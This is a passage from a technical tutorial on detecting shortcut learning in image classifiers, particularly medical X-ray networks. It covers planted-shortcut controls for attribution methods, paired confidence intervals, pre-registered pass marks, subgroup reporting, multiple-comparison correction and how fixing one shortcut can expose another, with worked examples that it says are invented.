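Large models also differ from the visual cortex in ways that make it unclear what "without feedback" means. Suppose reeds hide the middle of a kingfisher, leaving only its bill and tail visible. Neurons in V1 respond to small regions, so information about the tail can reach the neurons that respond to the bill by going to later areas, which send it back to V1. In a transformer, attention can combine information about the bill and tail within one layer. A later layer can then combine the result with information about the plumage, without any information having to return to an earlier layer.

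Attention still does not fully replace feedback. The third layer can use only what the first two have computed, so a result from the twelfth layer cannot change what the third computes. This matters if too few layers remain after the twelfth to use the result.

Backward masking shows a noise pattern after a photograph to interrupt processing that is still under way. It has no equivalent in a feedforward network, which processes the photograph and the pattern in separate runs, so the second cannot affect the first. Maniquet and colleagues therefore masked the images only for people. Adding the noise to the photograph would instead test the network's robustness to noise. Ablating late layers is a closer equivalent, although other layers may compensate, as in the work on self-repair.

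A language model has a loop that the other feedforward networks lack, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. But the only new information in that input is the choice of token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 17 bits, whereas feedback in the brain can carry graded signals from many neurons.

In a common design for models that read images, the image tokens come first and cannot use information from later text. If the model writes "the bird is behind reeds", that sentence can change what later tokens take from the image, but not how the model encoded the image. Written reasoning also differs from feedback in the brain because a tester can read and edit it.

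Models that reuse their layers are a closer parallel to the brain. Geiping and colleagues trained such a language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Before it produces a token, the model passes its activations through the same block of layers many times, and the user can choose how many. Maniquet and colleagues describe one version of CORnet, an image network, as approximately a very deep network whose layers share weights.

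This description also shows the limit of the parallel. A fixed number of repeats gives the same result as a longer feedforward network with copies of the same block, so a loop alone does not give a model access to different features. What it adds for the tester is a convenient place to interrupt the processing. Suppose a looped bird classifier gives these invented margins for "kingfisher":

| Repeats | Whole bird visible | Bill covered | D |
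|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The extra repeats raise the margin by 3.0 when the bill is covered but by only 1.0 when it is visible, so they help specifically with the missing bill. Without the column for the whole bird, the tester could not rule out that stopping early simply makes the network worse at everything.

Geiping's model also receives the original input at every repeat. In an image network with this design, a tester could replace the photograph with noise after a few repeats. This would be much closer to backward masking than anything possible in an ordinary transformer.

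### Human likeness and intended use

The argument's remaining assumption is that a feature people don't use must be a shortcut. The bird classifier shows why this is wrong in both directions. Suppose its developers want to find birds outside their normal range, and compare four cues it might use:

| Cue | Do people use it? | Do the developers want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plumage and bill | Yes | Yes |
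| River in the background | Yes | No |
| Faint feather pattern that holds up across cameras | No | Yes |
| Watermark | No | No |

Human-like mistakes don't show that a network relies on the feather pattern, as the developers want. A network could make the same mistakes as a person while relying on the river, and so be useless for this survey. Mistakes that no person would make don't rule out a network either, because it could make them while relying on the feather pattern.

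A tester judges human likeness by comparing the network's errors with people's, and intended use by measuring D for the intended features and the suspected shortcuts. Neither test requires the network to work like the brain. Lindsay (2022) makes a similar point in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers can try out neuroscientists' methods of analysis on artificial networks as long as the networks meet the methods' assumptions, even if the brain works differently.

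Research on the brain can still suggest what to test, such as whether a network infers a hidden part or whether a visible occluder affects it less than a deletion does. But even a harmonised network that scores 72.6% on human maps could change its answer when someone pastes a watermark onto a photograph of a sparrow. The direct test is to add the watermark and compare the network's answers.

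## Deciding whether the model passes

If pasting a watermark onto many photographs lowers a network's accuracy by 2 percentage points, the cause could be the watermark, the editing or chance, and the drop may be too small to matter. To decide whether the network passes, the tester needs controls, an estimate of the uncertainty and a pass mark chosen before the test.

### Controls for the edit and for the test

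As in the earlier tests, covering random regions with the same area and shape as the feature shows how much of a drop comes from the edit itself. The control has to use the same kind of edit as the test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tests a method that looks for shortcuts by replacing backgrounds or removing watermarks, then comparing the resulting change in the logit margin with the change from edits known to be harmless. When the harmless edits were simple pixel changes, the method also flagged 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When placebos of this kind were used as the comparison instead, it flagged none of them, and its original findings stayed the same. Alavi made this change after seeing the false alarms, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed on new data.

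To check that the test would detect a shortcut if there were one, which a random region can't show, the tester trains two more networks with the same architecture. In the first network's training data, an added mark predicts the diagnosis. In the second's, the same mark is unrelated to the diagnosis. The test must detect reliance on the mark in the first network but not in the second. The attribution maps in Adebayo's study would have failed the check on the second network, because they often highlighted a tag even for networks that ignored it.

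*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes one way to plant shortcuts in chest X-rays. The researchers gave each of five diagnoses its own symbol. On average, 81% of the training images had the right symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. For each diagnosis, one test set had the symbol on the X-rays of every patient with the condition, and another had it on the X-rays of every patient without it. A network that relies heavily on the symbols should be very accurate on the first set and very inaccurate on the second.

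### Making sure a network uses the planted shortcut

A network may ignore a planted shortcut if the intended features are enough to classify the images. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the class. A network trained on these images was also accurate when shown only the animals, so the dataset's creators were wrong to assume that an accurate network must be using the background.

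Their remedy is to make the intended features less useful. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a mark that depends on the new label. Without using the mark, no network can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and the limit is 50%. A network could exceed this by luck, but the chance of guessing at least 120 of 200 labels correctly is about 0.3%.

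Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images of pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random. In the images from one of the two classes, they blurred a region, changed its brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark. Because the labels were random, the roughly 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate must have relied almost entirely on the altered region. A correct attribution map would give that region nearly 100% of the total score.

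None of the five mapping methods did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the score on average. A random map would give it 40%. The maps were also often better at showing that a network had used the presence of a watermark than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative diagnosis.

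The researchers repeated the experiment with beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other, and the network was over 97% accurate. Its attention gave the articles 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run", in which developers try an attribution method on networks guaranteed to use a known feature before they trust the method on the real network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of methods, a score of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged.

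Networks trained on coin-toss labels are an extreme case, because they can use only the shortcut. A test that flags them may still miss a network that relies only partly on a shortcut, so the tester should also plant weaker shortcuts.

Tokas and colleagues tested Hide and Seek, their method of covering the patches that match a word, by adding a coloured block to training images, with one colour per class. They varied the share of images with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and trained a classifier at each step. As the share rose, the classifiers relied more on the block and less on real features, so the average score for real features should have fallen. The correlation between Hide and Seek's scores and this change was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was statistically significant.

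The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether these correlations cover 4 or 11 steps, though the reported p-values fit 11. They are also inconsistent about whether the researchers compared the scores with accuracy on clean images or with the gap between clean and marked images. More importantly, the researchers scored only the real features, not the block. The result shows that Hide and Seek detects when real features lose influence, but not that it would identify the block as the reason.

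### A worked case

Suppose a network diagnoses a lung disease from X-rays, and its developers have listed the hospital marker as "must not use" in their table of intended features. They test the network on 1,000 X-rays and train two control networks. All the results are invented:

| Network | Unedited | Random area covered | Marker removed | Marker swapped for the other class's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
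| Network under test | 92% | 91% | 90% | 71% |
| Planted marker, coin-toss labels | 98% | 97% | 50% | 2% |
| Markers unrelated to the diagnosis | 90% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Both marker tests flag the network with the planted shortcut and not the one trained without it, so the tester can go on to the network under test.

Removing the marker turned 35 of its right answers wrong and 15 of its wrong answers right. Because the same X-rays appear in both conditions, the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right among n X-rays, the drop in accuracy and its 95% interval are

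(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The removal caused a drop of (35 − 15)/1,000, or 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(50 − 0.4)/1,000, or 1.4 points. The swap turned 220 answers wrong and 10 right, for a drop of 21 ± 2.7 points. If the tester had treated the two conditions as separate groups of patients, the removal's result would have been 2 ± 2.5 points, which is too imprecise to show any drop.

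Covering a random area also lowered accuracy by 1 point, so the tester should compare its effect directly with that of removing the marker. Suppose the model classifies 30 X-rays correctly with the random area covered but incorrectly with the marker removed, and does the reverse for 20 others. The difference in accuracy is 1 ± 1.4 points, so the marker itself may have had no effect in the removal test.

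The swap needs a different control because it pastes in a marker instead of covering an area. The tester can replace each marker with one of the same style from another X-ray. If this lowers accuracy by only about 1 point, pasting explains very little of the 21-point drop.

### Why the two tests disagree

The marker and the lungs are redundant cues in most of these X-rays. Suppose the lungs add 1.0 to the margin for the right diagnosis, and the marker adds 2.0 if it is right and subtracts 2.0 if it is wrong. The margin is then 3.0 with the right marker, 1.0 with no marker and −1.0 with the wrong one, so swapping the marker changes the answer but removing it doesn't. The swap turned 220 answers wrong, and the removal can have turned at most 35 of those wrong too. The network was therefore right without a marker but wrong with a misleading one on at least 185 X-rays.

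The two tests predict what would happen in different situations. At a hospital that prints no markers, accuracy should be about 90% if nothing else changes. But suppose the marker for ill patients comes from a specialist clinic, and the clinic starts sending its patients to the general hospital for X-rays. Their X-rays will then have the marker that the network associates with healthy patients, so the network will miss many of those who are ill.

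### Setting the pass mark

The developers should set the pass mark before they see the results, so that they can't choose one they know their network meets. The mark should depend on how many extra errors would be acceptable in use. Suppose they decide that neither removing nor swapping the marker may lower accuracy by 5 points or more. The network passes a test if the whole interval for the drop in accuracy is below 5 points, and fails if the whole interval is above 5. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and they need more X-rays.

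The interval for the removal test runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the network passes that test. The interval for the swap test runs from 18.3 to 23.7 points, so it fails that one. The developers required the network to pass both, so it fails overall.

A model does not pass just because the drop is not statistically significant. If the developers had removed the marker from only 100 X-rays, and three answers had turned wrong and one right, the drop would have been 2 ± 3.9 points. The formula is rough with so few changed answers. The interval includes both zero and a drop of 5.9 points, so the result is inconclusive. If about 5% of answers change, the developers would need about 1,900 X-rays for a margin of error of 1 point.

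The pass mark should also limit the share of answers that change. If 100 of the 1,000 answers turn wrong and 100 turn right, accuracy stays the same although the edit changed a fifth of the diagnoses. When a network relies on several shortcuts, editing one of them can change few answers. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, and changing one shortcut rarely changed an answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while a test based on the logit margin found all eight shortcuts.

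### Subgroups and many comparisons

Average accuracy can hide where the errors are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the swap gave these results:

| Patients | Turned wrong | Turned right | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ill | 120 | 2 | 59 ± 7.1 points |
| 800 healthy | 100 | 8 | 11.5 ± 2.4 points |

The overall drop of 21 points therefore hides that a misleading marker makes the network miss more than half of the ill patients. The developers should report such results separately for each diagnosis, hospital, age group and sex, with the number of patients in each. An inconclusive result for a small group should not count as a pass.

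Testing many features also produces false alarms. If a network relies on none of 20 features, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holm's method, which Alavi uses, keeps this overall chance at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With four tests and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three features count as detected.

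Developers need to correct for running multiple tests when they claim that the network relies on particular features. They don't need this correction to decide that a network passes if it must meet every pass mark, because a single real violation makes the pass wrong, and adding tests can't make that violation easier to miss. But if they test many versions of the network and release the first that passes, that version may have passed by luck, so they should test it again on new X-rays.

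### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Reliance on a patient's age is harder to judge than reliance on a marker, because some diseases are more common in older people. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues therefore count reliance on age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. To detect such shortcuts, they varied how strongly networks encoded age and measured how the networks' fairness changed.

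The networks were trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. During training, a second output predicted the patient's age, and the researchers used an adjustable setting to control how this output affected the layers it shared with the diagnosis. Positive settings made the shared layers encode age more strongly, and negative settings less strongly. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 settings and five random starts for each.

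The encoding of age was measured by training a linear probe to predict age from each frozen network's activations. The probe's average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age. Unfairness was measured by estimating how quickly the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. A score of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade, since e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105.

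They did this with the original training data and with two altered selections of it:

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the probe's error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116, not significant |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tended to be fairer. The test therefore detected a shortcut in the original data, a much stronger one in the biased data, and none in the balanced data, as it should have.

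The amount of age information a network encoded was alone a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among networks whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

Removing a feature once compares only two conditions, and the removal may itself damage the network. A series of networks that encode the feature to different degrees shows whether unfairness rises and falls with the encoding. General damage is less likely to explain that pattern. One of these networks can also replace the original. In a separate test involving race and enlarged hearts, some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

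However, every point in the series is a separately trained network, so the result describes the training setup rather than any one network. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its strength. They also warn that the results can mislead if some subgroups are small. They excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

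Brown and colleagues' result for acne shows how hard it can be to rule out a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the networks were much worse at detecting acne in older patients. The correlation was −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075, and they conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. But −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result seems inconclusive.

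### What to do after a failure

The quickest fix for the X-ray network that failed the swap test is to cover the marker automatically before every diagnosis. Accuracy should then be about 90%, if the software finds every marker. Ablating the marker's direction inside the network also avoids retraining, but *ShortKit-ML* notes that directions linked to a bias may remain afterwards.

The developers could address the cause by collecting training X-rays in which each marker appears equally often with and without the disease. In Brown's study, balanced data made the networks fairer without lowering performance (the average AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data). With biased data, training the networks to encode age less strongly only roughly halved the unfairness, and it slightly lowered performance.

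If new data are unavailable, the developers can retrain on edited copies of the existing data, with markers assigned at random and the diagnoses unchanged. They should check a sample of the edits by hand, because an edit that accidentally changes the intended feature makes the label wrong. Alavi tested the effect of such errors on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, using a version of training that randomised only the background. When 5% of the edited images also had the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

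### Removing one shortcut can expose another

The developers should then rerun the whole table of tests, because fixing one shortcut can increase errors from another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) using UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training images.

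The table shows how far accuracy fell below the average when one or both shortcuts were misleading. The average weights each group's accuracy by how common the group is in training. Group DRO, the method used on Waterbirds, needs labels for the shortcuts it should counter.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
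| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Countering the background shortcut more than doubled the drop from the other shortcut. A developer who retested only the background would have reported that its drop shrank from 15.3 to 4.2 points and missed the increase in the other.

Li and colleagues say that the network's reliance on the other shortcut grew. Alavi's analysis of a simplified linear model shows that errors can increase even if that reliance does not. Suppose the car adds 3 to the margin for the right answer, a matching background adds 2, and a misleading object subtracts 4. The margin is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network answers correctly. If the network stops using the background, the object still subtracts 4, but the background no longer offsets it. The margin falls to 3 − 4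 = −1, and the network answers incorrectly.

In this model, the worst case still improves. When both shortcuts mislead, the margin rises from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since the drop when both shortcuts mislead shrank in every row. To find out whether reliance itself has grown, the tester should compare D for the object before and after the fix.

Alavi found the same trade-off on the bird photographs. Retraining against the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Retraining against the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after retraining against the background, to 85.8% after retraining against the watermark, and to 98.2% after retraining against both. In the pictures with eight shortcuts,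 countering four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters, and Li and colleagues found that adding a similar one to test images raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. For a network whose last layer had been retrained to reduce reliance on texture, the rise was 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

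The shortcuts measured in these studies were planted or already known. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that removing known shortcuts can also lead a network to exploit unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025), which tried to reduce several shortcuts at once, says the effects of their interactions are unknown. The retest should therefore include the edits already on the list and a new search for shortcuts, using attribution maps or a sliding patch.

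The tester should make each known feature misleading alone and then in combination. Five features give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which is manageable on 1,000 X-rays, but 20 features give more than a million. If the list is long, the tester can start by testing each feature alone, every pair that includes the shortcut just fixed, and all the forbidden features together.
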